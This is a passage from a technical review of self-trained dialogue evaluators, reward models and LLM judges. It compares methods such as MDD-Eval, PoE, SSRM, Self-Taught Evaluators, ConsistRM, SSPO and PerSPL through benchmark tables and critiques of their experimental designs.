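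GRAM's method is closer to DEB's. The model first learns to generate pairs of responses to each prompt, without labels for which is better. It then learns from human preferences to pick the better one. The larger model reached 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for the same kind of reward model without the first stage. GRAM also softens the preference labels slightly, but softening alone gave 80.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the unlabelled responses.

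To test how much the domain of the unlabelled text matters, Wang and colleagues trained reward models for summaries with 5,000 labelled pairs. In three of the four versions, the model first learned from 100,000 unlabelled pairs:

| Unlabelled response pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

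Unlabelled responses from other tasks provided more than half of the gain, and responses from the target task provided the rest.

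## What each part gained in dialogue evaluation

Most of the *MDD-Eval* student's improvement over its teacher came from the pseudo-labels, and the two extra losses added about half as much. Zhang and colleagues compared four evaluators: the teacher, a student trained only on pseudo-labels, a student also trained to predict hidden words, and the full student, which added a consistency penalty. They trained each version five times from different random starts and averaged the scores. Across six sets of responses, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.371 for the teacher and 0.442, 0.466 and 0.476 for the three students, in that order. The best earlier evaluator, DEB, averaged 0.407.

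### MDD-Eval's results by benchmark

Each of the six benchmarks covers a different kind of conversation. The teacher's human labels all came from everyday chat. The student's pseudo-labelled data covered the first four kinds in the table, but not films or Twitter.

| Benchmark | Rated responses | DEB | Teacher | Student, pseudo-labels only | With word prediction | With consistency too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
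| Everyday chat | 900 | 0.486 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.546 | 0.579 |
| Assigned personas | 900 | 0.579 | 0.528 | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.621 |
| Knowledge-based chat | 360 | 0.116 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.484 | 0.520 |
| Empathetic chat | 300 | 0.395 | 0.345 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.374 |
| Films | 9,500 | 0.649 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.524 | 0.537 |
| Twitter | 9,990 | 0.214 | 0.249 | 0.258 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Average | | 0.407 | 0.371 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.476 |
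| Average without knowledge-based chat | | 0.465 | 0.401 | 0.456 | 0.462 | 0.468 |

Training on pseudo-labels alone raised the score on five benchmarks but lowered it slightly, by 0.019, on everyday chat. The teacher had learned that domain from human labels, while the student had only the teacher's predictions. The drop suggests that a developer who needs an evaluator for one domain and already has human labels for it may gain nothing from pseudo-labels alone.

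About three quarters of the total gain from pseudo-labels came from films and knowledge-based chat. The gain on films is surprising because the student had no film conversations to train on. It probably improved because this benchmark contains only sampled lines and no chatbot output, so an evaluator mostly has to detect lines that belong to another conversation. The student was trained to do this on four collections, and DEB on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, which would also explain why DEB did best on films. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the Reddit exchanges may have included talk about films.

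Together, the two added losses raised scores on three benchmarks (everyday, persona and knowledge-based chat) and lowered them on the other three. On Twitter, the full student scored 0.227, below its teacher's 0.249. The averages rise at every step, so they don't show these differences.

Word prediction helped on three of the four kinds of conversation in the student's training data and hurt on the two kinds outside it. On the fourth, empathetic chat, word prediction made no difference and the consistency penalty lowered the score by 0.030. With only 300 responses, that could be chance.

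The knowledge-based chat benchmark affects the averages more than anything else in the table. Without it, pseudo-labels still improve on the teacher by 0.055, but word prediction and the consistency penalty add only about 0.006 each, and the student's lead over DEB shrinks from 0.069 to 0.003. The benchmark is still relevant because the method is meant for judging unfamiliar kinds of conversation, but it has only 360 responses for such a large effect on the results.

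The full student outscored all the earlier evaluators on three of the six benchmarks. DEB beat it on films and empathetic chat, and D-score, which has a version trained on Twitter conversations, beat it on Twitter with a score of 0.301.

### What the ablation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues tested the consistency penalty only together with word prediction, so the gain of 0.010 measures its benefit when added to that loss. They also don't report the spread across the five runs, which makes a difference of that size hard to interpret.

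A more serious gap is that the researchers did not also train a student on the class they intended for each reply, rather than on the teacher's pseudo-labels. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 0.071 gain came from the teacher's labels and how much from having many new kinds of bad reply in four kinds of conversation.

As a related control, they retrained three earlier evaluators, USR, USL-H and GRADE, on the same four collections combined, using each evaluator's usual self-supervised training. USL-H's average rose from 0.347 to 0.369, but USR's fell from 0.358 to 0.317 and GRADE's from 0.394 to 0.379. Training on more kinds of conversation is therefore not enough by itself. The control still doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution, because these evaluators also lacked the student's altered replies and larger encoder.

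The choice of benchmarks probably makes all the evaluators look better than they are. One criterion for selecting a dataset was that most leading evaluators had already achieved fairly good correlations on it. The responses also came from systems that were weak even in 2022, mainly small recurrent networks, early transformers and GPT-2.

### A simpler student on more data

The larger test in *PoE* comes closest to a replication. Zhang and colleagues used 16 datasets of rated responses, 11 from the same kinds of conversation as the training data and five from other kinds. As one baseline, they trained a single model with cross-entropy alone, without word prediction or a consistency penalty, on the two million pairs that DEB had labelled.

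These are the average Spearman correlations. The last row averages all 16 datasets equally:

| Conversations | Datasets | DEB | MDD-Eval | Single model | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned personas | 4 | 0.474 | 0.492 | 0.572 | 0.584 |
| Everyday chat | 3 | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.487 | 0.507 |
| Knowledge-based chat | 2 | 0.225 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.385 |
| Empathetic chat | 1 | 0.396 | 0.376 | 0.441 | 0.464 |
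| Reddit | 1 | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.432 |
| Outside the training domains | 5 | 0.368 | 0.357 | 0.403 | 0.429 |
| All | 16 | 0.401 | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.479 |

The single model beat DEB, the evaluator that labelled its training data, on 13 of the 16 datasets. This is the second and broader case of a student outperforming its labeller. The two models also use different encoders, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

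Zhang and colleagues describe the single model as on par with MDD-Eval, but by their own figures it was ahead on 13 datasets and averaged 0.403 outside the training domains, against 0.357 for MDD-Eval. MDD-Eval was better on only one of the two knowledge-based chat datasets, where it scored 0.558 and the single model 0.413. That dataset consists of the same 360 responses that had dominated MDD-Eval's original test. On the other dataset, with 4,500 responses, the single model was slightly ahead (0.317 against 0.305), and even DEB reached 0.299. Contexts in the larger dataset are about a fifth as long, so MDD-Eval's advantage may be in long contexts more than in knowledge-based chat.

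The single model's lead doesn't show that the extra losses are unnecessary, because the two evaluators, as the two papers describe them, also differ in their labeller, confidence threshold and training data. Any of these differences could explain the lead. The single model also uses RoBERTa-base instead of the larger RoBERTa-large, but the smaller encoder should have been a handicap, so it can't be the reason.

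The paper also contradicts itself about the training data. Its text says that the single model had more data than MDD-Eval, two million pairs against 600,000. But the captions of the results tables say that evaluators marked with a plus sign, including MDD-Eval, trained on the same data as PoE. The scores don't show which is right. On the Reddit dataset, MDD-Eval scores 0.401 in one table and 0.289 in another, as one might expect if only the first version had trained on PoE's Reddit conversations. But the two versions score similarly on most of the other datasets.

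The comparison doesn't support adding the losses, whether the text or the captions are right. If the text is right, more data and a better labeller may have made up for the missing losses, so the losses could still be useful. If the captions are right, both evaluators had the same data, and the one with the extra losses did worse on most datasets.

(The Reddit dataset may look like MDD-Eval's old Twitter benchmark under a new name, because the two papers list the same number of responses and the same average lengths. DEB, however, scored 0.214 on the Twitter benchmark and 0.379 on the Reddit one, while its scores on the other shared benchmarks hardly moved. They are probably different datasets, with an error in one paper's description.)

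The older evaluators' results are another hint that the data mattered. When Zhang and colleagues retrained three of them on PoE's pseudo-labelled data, all three improved outside the training domains. USL-H rose from 0.334 to 0.347, GRADE from 0.296 to 0.324 and USR from 0.209 to 0.366. In the *MDD-Eval* control, which trained the same evaluators on combined conversations without pseudo-labels, two of the three got worse. The contrast is only suggestive because the benchmarks and collections differed.

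### What PoE's adapters added

PoE ("panel of experts") has one shared RoBERTa encoder, plus a set of adapters and an output layer for each of the five collections. Adapters are small extra modules that sit between the encoder's layers. A training pair from everyday chat updates the shared encoder and the everyday adapters, but not the other four sets. After this joint training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained each set of adapters further on its own collection.

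How PoE scores a response depends on whether the conversation belongs to a known kind. If it does, the matching expert alone decides. If not, the score is the plain average of all five experts' probabilities,

score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5.

The single model is a good baseline for the adapters because it has the same type of encoder and the same training data. The adapters raised the average from 0.485 to 0.502 on the 11 datasets from known domains and from 0.403 to 0.429 on the other five. Each figure is a mean of ten runs. On six of the 16 datasets, PoE was significantly better than the single model, MDD-Eval and a set of five separate models. Part of the gain may come from the extra round of adapter training, which the single model did not receive.

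The five separate models, each trained on one collection, averaged 0.444 over all the datasets, less than the single model's 0.459. Specialising models apparently helps only when they share most of what they learn.

PoE, which runs five experts, took two and a half minutes to score 10,000 responses on one graphics card, compared with about 30 seconds for the single model. Averaging the parameters of the five experts beforehand leaves only one set of adapters to run. This version is clearly better for practical use, because it brought the time back down to about 30 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 0.479 to 0.478.

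Across all 16 datasets, the single model scored 0.058 higher than its labeller, and the adapters added another 0.020. Even PoE was weak on the hardest material. It scored 0.354 on ConTurE, a dataset of responses from ten of the strongest chatbots of its day, though no other evaluator in the test did better.

### Small trained evaluators against LLM judges

LLM judges arrived soon after PoE. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested 30 LLMs as dialogue evaluators and found that GPT-4 agreed best with human ratings. Performance varied widely between models. For the relevance of single responses, the average Pearson correlation (which compares scores, not ranks) with the reference ratings was 0.08 for BLOOM-7B and 0.59 for Tulu-13B. GPT-4 had supplied some of those ratings, so the averages partly measure agreement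 with another LLM.

Self-trained classifiers were still useful at that point. In *xDial-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) rebuilt PoE on a multilingual encoder, fine-tuned several LLMs of about 7 billion parameters on synthetic examples, and combined the two kinds of evaluator. Across ten languages, their best evaluator beat the ChatGPT of early 2023 by 0.065 in average Pearson correlation on single responses.

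In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 66 million parameters to tell good replies from adversarial ones. The small model was also more accurate than GPT-4 at this task on DailyDialog++, classifying 91.1% of replies correctly against 88.9%. GPT-4 rejected more of the adversarial replies (97.4% against 90.3%) but turned down about a fifth of the good ones, while the small model accepted 91.8% of them.

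The small model also agreed better with human ratings than any LLM did alone:

| Evaluator | Everyday chat | Assigned personas | Knowledge-based chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.666 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| Best LLM result without it | 0.648 | 0.693 | 0.702 |
| Small model and Claude 3 Haiku combined | 0.703 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

The combination multiplies the LLM's score by a coefficient based on 1 − d + p, where p is the small model's probability that the reply is good and d is the scaled distance between its vectors for the context and the reply. The coefficient would be 1.7 for a reply with p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, and 0.3 for one with p = 0.1 and d = 0.8. The small model can thus raise the score of an unusual but good reply that the LLM scored too low.

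The test strongly favored the small model, which had trained on thousands of replies of the same kinds. For two of the three datasets, GPT-4 had written both the training and the test replies, though native speakers revised the test samples before rating. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version on everyday chat alone and tried it on the other two datasets, where it raised the correlations of three LLMs with about 70 billion parameters by between 0.01 and 0.09. They give no score for that version by itself. The strongest LLM in the study, GPT-4, was two years old by then.

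The DSTC12 evaluation track, a 2025 competition, was a harder test. Teams had to score whole conversations on ten qualities, from empathy to lack of repetition, using models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The 120 test conversations were between students and six modern assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a simple prompt, achieved an average correlation of only 0.168 but still beat both teams.

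One of those teams tried small trained models as well as prompting. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, trained a ModernBERT regression model and a classifier for each quality, using 429 rated conversations from three sources for training and validation. The competition ignored minus signs when it averaged the correlations, so an evaluator earned credit for ranking conversations backwards. The fourth column below restores the signs:

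| Evaluator | Validation, signs ignored | Test, signs ignored | Test, signs kept | Test, overall quality only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 baseline, prompted | Not reported | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Team's prompted LLMs (7 to 8 billion parameters) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Regression models | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Classifiers | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

With the signs kept, the small regression models matched the baseline across the ten qualities. On overall quality, which is probably what most developers want to know, both prompted evaluators did far better than the regression models.

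The trained models' sharp drop from validation to test is the more instructive result. The regression model's correlation for relevance fell from 0.79 to −0.10. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and point to inconsistent rating scales. In the development data, four qualities were scored from 0 to 100, but most scores lay between 6 and 10, as if some raters had used a ten-point scale. The regression model did best in validation on those same four qualities. It may simply have learned to recognise which batch of conversations used which scale, and that was no help on the test set.

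The human labels were also limited, with only one rater per conversation. But noise doesn't explain the LLM judges' error, since all the automatic evaluators favoured Mistral's model, which people ranked much lower.

Larger judges have not matched people either. *MEDAL* (2025) tested judges, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, on detecting particular problems in chatbot responses from conversations in several languages. Two human annotators, each measured against the other, both did significantly better than the best model at finding every kind of problem except uninterpretable text.

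None of these 2025 results directly tests self-training. The small models in *DRE* and the DSTC12 track were trained on ratings or on replies with a known class, and neither comparison included MDD-Eval or PoE. A small evaluator can evidently match a much larger judge when the test responses resemble its training data. On conversations with modern assistants, a short prompt to an 8-billion-parameter model was the better way to estimate overall quality and needed no training data.

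## Self-training in reward models and LLM judges

Reward models and many LLM judges learn from pairs of responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the evaluator learns to predict that choice. A chatbot can write as many unlabelled pairs as a developer wants. Some methods label these pairs using the evaluator's own choices instead of a person's. Others make one response worse on purpose and label the other as better.

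### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model gives each response a score r, but the human label only says which response won. Most reward models connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a strength of exp(r) and makes its chance of winning proportional to that strength:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

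The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the score of the response that the person preferred and r₋ is the score of the other. Suppose the person preferred "Start your timer, here we go" to the reply about eating cake before the gym, and a reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The predicted probability that the first is preferred is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70.

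The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If A beats B with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C with the same probability, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so A must beat C with probability 0.94. Human choices don't always follow this rule. A preference model avoids the assumption by reading both responses together and predicting which is better, without scoring either one separately. LLM judges that compare two answers work the same way.

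### SSRM: the model labels the pairs

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies ordinary self-training to preference models. In each round of the method, SSRM, the model gives every unlabelled pair a hard label for which response is better. It then trains further on the original labelled pairs and on the newly labelled pairs where it gave the chosen response a probability of at least 0.8.

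The researchers ran three rounds on about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models. Llama3-8B started with one sixteenth of the labels and Gemma-2B with a quarter. These are their accuracies on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model and training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 1/16 of the labels | 96.1% | 40.8% | 62.4% | 76.1% | 68.8% |
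| After three rounds of SSRM | 98.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| All labels | 98.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B, 1/4 of the labels | 90.8% | 36.0% | 31.4% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| After three rounds of SSRM | 94.4% | 35.7% | 53.8% | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| All labels | 95.0% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 65.8% |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on a small share of the labels and training on all of them for Llama3-8B, and 76% for Gemma-2B. These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. The unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets as the labelled ones, so the model never had to label an unfamiliar kind of conversation. Llama3-8B also started with about 44,000 labelled pairs, one sixteenth of the total. He and colleagues chose that fraction partly because a larger one left little room for improvement.

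Gemma's average score doesn't show its failure on Chat Hard, where it picked the worse response about 64% of the time both before and after self-training. Untrained Gemma scored 50% on Chat Hard, and training on the first labelled pairs lowered this to 36% before any pseudo-labels were used. Self-training preserved this wrong preference, and even training on all the labels raised the score to only 37.5%. He et al. attribute the problem to opposite length preferences in Chat and Chat Hard, which they say a small model cannot satisfy at once.

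Most of Gemma's unlabelled pairs were never used for training. Of roughly 525,000 pairs, about 135,000 passed the threshold in the first round and 228,000 in the last. The model had become more confident and, according to the researchers' measurements, better calibrated.

Without any new labels, SSRM also raised the average score of PairRM, an existing reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, from 58.0% to 70.1%. PairRM's accuracy on Safety rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. The Safety gain is surprising because a model that is wrong on 60% of safety pairs should mislabel most similar pairs and then learn from those mistakes. The confidence threshold may have removed many of the wrong labels, or the new data may have contained easier safety pairs than the benchmark.

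A better reward model should also train a better chatbot. The researchers had Gemma label the same pairs before and after SSRM, and trained a chatbot on each set of labels. GPT-4 rated the chatbot trained on the earlier labels 1.76 out of 10 and the one trained on the later labels 2.29, so the later labels helped, although both chatbots were poor.

### Self-Taught Evaluators: the construction gives the label

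Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained an LLM judge on pairs whose labels came from neither people nor the judge. They took 20,582 instructions that people had written to chatbots, mostly reasoning tasks, and built each pair like this:

1. A language model answers the instruction normally. This is the better response.
2. The model rewrites the instruction so that it is closely related but asks for something different.
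3. It writes a good answer to the rewritten instruction. As an answer to the original, this is the worse response.

For instance, if a user asks for a four-week plan to reach 30 push-ups, the worse response might be an excellent plan for reaching 30 pull-ups. Like the adversarial replies in DailyDialog++, it is fluent and on a related topic, so a judge has to check whether it answers the request. A judge trained with this method scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% when the worse responses came from asking for a bad answer.

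The judge also generates the written reasoning it learns from. For each pair, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgements and kept one at random from those that reached the correct verdict, dropping the pair if there were none. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the selected judgements and used the new judge to write the reasoning for the next round. Each round trained the original Llama model rather than the previous round's judge.

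This filter checks the verdict but barely tests the reasoning. A judge that guessed would almost certainly reach the expected verdict at least once in 15 attempts. The filter can also let wrong labels through. Suppose the response labeled "worse" is actually better, and the judge picks it nine times out of ten. If the attempts are independent, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) that at least one of the 15 will match the wrong label, in which case the judge will train on an argument for the wrong answer.

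The final judge scored 88.3% on RewardBench, nearly matching the 88.8% of a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses rated by people. For a closer comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama judge on HelpSteer2's labels. The judge trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on constructed pairs after one round (85.6% against 83.9%) but slightly lower after four (87.0% against 87.7%). It was still better at judging reasoning (85.1% against 82.2%), even though the constructed pairs came from reasoning tasks. Training on both human and constructed labels did almost no better than training on human labels alone.

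This judge still depended on human judgement, although no one labelled pairs of responses for it. People wrote the instructions, and the starting model was a finished chatbot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this model already had to be reasonably well aligned with human preferences, and they didn't test smaller models.

### A large gain on RewardBench, a small one on MT-Bench

Wang and colleagues tested the judge on three benchmarks after each round. The MT-Bench column shows the judge's agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers, excluding ties. The HelpSteer2 column shows its accuracy at picking the response that people rated higher.

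| Round | RewardBench | Chat Hard part of RewardBench | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4% | 58.9% | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 75.4% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 79.1% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 84.2% | 78.9% | 71.0% |

The RewardBench score rose by 12.9 points and agreement on MT-Bench by 1.1. After the first round, agreement on MT-Bench didn't improve, while the Chat Hard score rose by another 15 points.

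The most likely reason is that the judge became good at detecting the kind of error in its training pairs, where the losing response answers a slightly different instruction from the one given. Many Chat Hard pairs contain the same error. A judge should detect it, but when people compare two answers from good chatbots, both usually address the request, and the choice depends on other qualities.

The gap doesn't prove that the later rounds were useless or that the judge had overfitted to RewardBench. People often disagree about MT-Bench answers, which limits how high any judge can score, and GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. Accuracy on HelpSteer2, whose labels also come from people, rose by 5.5 points. Still, a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have greatly overestimated how much the judge's agreement with people had improved.

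### Constructed errors in images and video

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, extended the approach to judges of answers about images, using a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. For captions and other long answers, the model altered details in one response, such as an object's colour or number. For questions with short answers, it answered each question 16 times. The most common answer became the better response if it occurred at least five times, and a different answer, chosen at random, became the worse one. Because these short-answer labels come from the model's own votes, they can be wrong on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

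The judge trained only on pairs that it judged correctly in both orders, which removes many verdicts based on position. As it improved, more judgements passed: 19% at the start and 43% by the fourth round. Lin and colleagues report these scores on two benchmarks, each with three of its categories:

| Benchmark or category | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **VL-RewardBench** | 0.383 | 0.538 |
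| General instructions | 0.297 | 0.503 |
| Hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 |
| Reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| **Multimodal RewardBench** | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| Questions about images | 0.565 | 0.689 |
| General | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Safety | 0.317 | 0.329 |

The final judge matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VL-RewardBench (0.536) but was far behind it on Multimodal RewardBench (0.721). Guessing would score about 0.50, so the judge was only slightly better than chance on both. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop, so the benchmarks weren't a fully independent test.

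The results by category show that a judge's improvement depends heavily on which errors its developer constructs. The judge became much better at noticing invented details, which resemble the altered captions. It hardly improved on safety, and Lin and colleagues had made no unsafe responses for it to learn from.

Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the majority answers with the datasets' correct answers, but this worked less well. The judge's verdicts agreed with the majority answers more often, so using those answers produced more training examples. Their advantage shrank when the two training sets were the same size. Lin and colleagues suggest that a correct verdict can come with unsound reasoning. In one example, the judge picked the right response for its style and missed a transcription error in the other. This is a reason to distrust filtering by verdict, but it doesn't explain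 why majority answers would do better than correct ones.

Constructed examples can also target one known weakness. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check whether a description matches a video. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified which of two events came first 64% of the time, but when it scored descriptions one at a time, it separated the correct order from the reversed one only 52% of the time. It distinguished correct events from wrong ones more than 90% of the time.

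TemporalJudge has a model describe three segments of a video. Joining the descriptions in order gives a true claim, and swapping any two gives a false one. The order of the segments determines the label, and the judge from the previous round only selects which examples to use. It checks how clearly each description matches its own segment and not the other two, and the clearest 60% go into training. The judge can therefore let through a bad description, but its errors about the order of events don't affect the labels. The trained judge became better at recognising event order across several video models and benchmarks.

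### ConsistRM: a judge trained on its own verdicts

Developers can construct labels only for errors they can produce on purpose, but a judge's own verdicts can label any pair of responses, including two ordinary chatbot answers that differ in tone or usefulness. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train judges on their own verdicts, without human labels.

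The judge writes eight critiques of each pair, and each ends in a vote of −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The pseudo-label is the sign of the sum of the average current vote and the pair's average label from earlier rounds. Suppose five votes favour the first answer and three the second, so the current average is −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1, −1 and +1, their average is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the pseudo-label favours the second answer even though most of the current votes favour the first.

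Votes that match the pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. The matching critiques most similar in meaning to the rest receive a bonus of 0.1.

Past labels stabilise training but make an early mistake hard to reverse. If every earlier label favours the first answer, the past average is −1. Even if all eight votes then favoured the second answer, the sum would only reach 0, which gives no label for that round.

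Liang and colleagues compared ConsistRM with plain majority voting and with reinforcement learning on human labels. The averages cover five benchmarks, and Chatbot Arena is the one made of ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers:

| Training | Qwen3-4B: RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | Average | Qwen3-8B: RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 63.3% | 68.6% | 81.6% | 63.8% | 70.9% |
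| Human labels | 80.0% | 64.7% | 69.8% | 85.4% | 65.4% | 72.5% |
| Majority vote | 81.6% | 61.8% | 69.5% | 85.3% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 85.6% | 67.7% | 73.5% |

ConsistRM had the best average on both models, ahead even of human labels, but only by about one point. Majority voting on the smaller model again improved RewardBench (by 3.0 points) without improving agreement with people, as its Chatbot Arena score fell by 1.5 points. But the larger model gained on both.

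*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, notes that labels chosen by majority vote follow the model's current distribution of answers and give no independent guarantee of correctness. In reasoning models, training on these labels can help at first and then collapse.

A constructed label can also be wrong, but its errors depend on how well the construction worked, not on the judge's own predictions, so they are less likely to reinforce the judge's existing mistakes. *MDD-Eval* used both sources of labels and dropped bad replies that the teacher classified as good. Self-Taught Evaluators and ConsistRM used different models and data, so their results don't show which source gives a better judge.

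### Labelling single answers

Many collections have only one answer to each prompt, so there is no pair to compare. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, proposed to label each answer as winning or losing according to whether its reward exceeds a threshold δ. Their method, SSPO, trains a chatbot directly and uses the chatbot's own probabilities as the reward:

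r(x, y) = (β / length of y) × log π(y|x),

where π is the probability that the chatbot gives to answer y to prompt x, and β is a constant. SSPO estimates how the rewards of winning and losing answers are distributed in the labelled pairs. It then picks the δ that minimises

P(winning) × (share of winning answers below δ) + P(losing) × (share of losing answers above δ).

If 10% of winning answers fall below δ, 20% of losing answers lie above it, and both classes are equally common, 15% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. SSPO has no confidence threshold, so it labels even answers right next to δ. It limits the effect of wrong labels by relying almost entirely on the labelled pairs at first and shifting towards the pseudo-labels later.

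Lee and colleagues prove that some threshold separates all the winning answers from all the losing ones with high probability, provided the two groups' rewards are far enough apart. This is a strong condition. For 611 pairs and a probability of 95%, the average rewards would have to be about nine standard deviations apart if both groups had bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Their plots show the two groups overlapping early in training, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the early labels are accurate.

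With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers, SSPO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 26.7%, compared with 18.2% for the best competing method and 14.9% for SSRM. On Llama3-8B, SSPO had no advantage over SSRM (14.8% versus 14.9%), but it was clearly ahead with ten times as many labels.

These figures measure the quality of a chatbot's answers, as judged by GPT-4, not how accurately SSPO labels responses. The chatbot may have improved mainly by imitating good examples. For instance, after training it explained how to sew on a button in numbered steps, much like an answer in the unlabelled data.

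### Why scores from different prompts can't be compared

A single threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing for every prompt. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any number c(x) to both leaves it unchanged:

σ((r₊ + c(x)) − (r₋ + c(x))) = σ(r₊ − r₋).

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give an example with two prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer:

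| | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred, centred | Rejected, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 101 | 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, and its loss is the same for each. But a threshold of 50 would label both answers to prompt A good and both answers to prompt B bad. No other threshold labels all four correctly, because prompt A's rejected answer scores 99 points higher than prompt B's preferred one. Subtracting each pair's average score lets a threshold of 0 label all four correctly. SSRM avoids the problem because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

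SSPO's rewards can also shift between prompts because they depend on how predictable an answer's words are. For example, a wrong multiplication table could easily get a higher reward than a good poem.

Choi and colleagues measured such shifts in video judging. They split the scores of a true claim and a copy with its events reordered into a shared midpoint and a gap. The midpoint varied about twice as much from video to video as the gap did. Removing the midpoints raised AUC, the probability that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, from 0.54 to 0.69. The judge's scores therefore contained more information about event order than comparing raw scores across videos revealed.

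### PerSPL: centring the scores

PerSPL trains a reward model for individual users, each of whom has labelled only a few dozen pairs or so. It works in rounds:

1. Train on the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and a small penalty on the squared average of each pair's two scores, ((r₊ + r₋)/2)². The penalty pulls the middle of every pair towards 0.
2. For each user, fit a curve that converts scores into the probability that this user would have preferred the answer. The curve can never fall as the score rises.
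3. Label single answers from a shared pool as good if this probability is above a threshold τ and bad if it is below 1 − τ. Leave out the rest.
4. Start the reward model afresh and train it on the labelled pairs and the pseudo-labels.

The same answer can be good for one user and bad for another. PerSPL trains a small component on top of a frozen reward model that has already learned from many other preferences, so it doesn't start from a few labels alone.

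Xu and colleagues tested the penalty and the unlabelled answers separately and together. The table gives the accuracy for users whose labels took part in the main training. HelpSteer2's users are simulated from human ratings, while the summaries have real users' choices:

| Training | HelpSteer2, similar tastes | HelpSteer2, more varied tastes | Summaries, 100 labels per user | Summaries, 150 labels per user |
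|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 70.9% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| With centring | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| With unlabelled answers | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| With both | 71.6% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The unlabelled answers lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring alone made almost no difference, as expected, because it leaves the ranking within each pair nearly unchanged. A developer who tested only pairwise accuracy would therefore not notice that the scores were unsuitable for labelling single answers.

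The unlabelled answers added only 0 to 0.6 points for new users, who supplied a few labels after the main training. The confidence interval included zero in three of the four settings.

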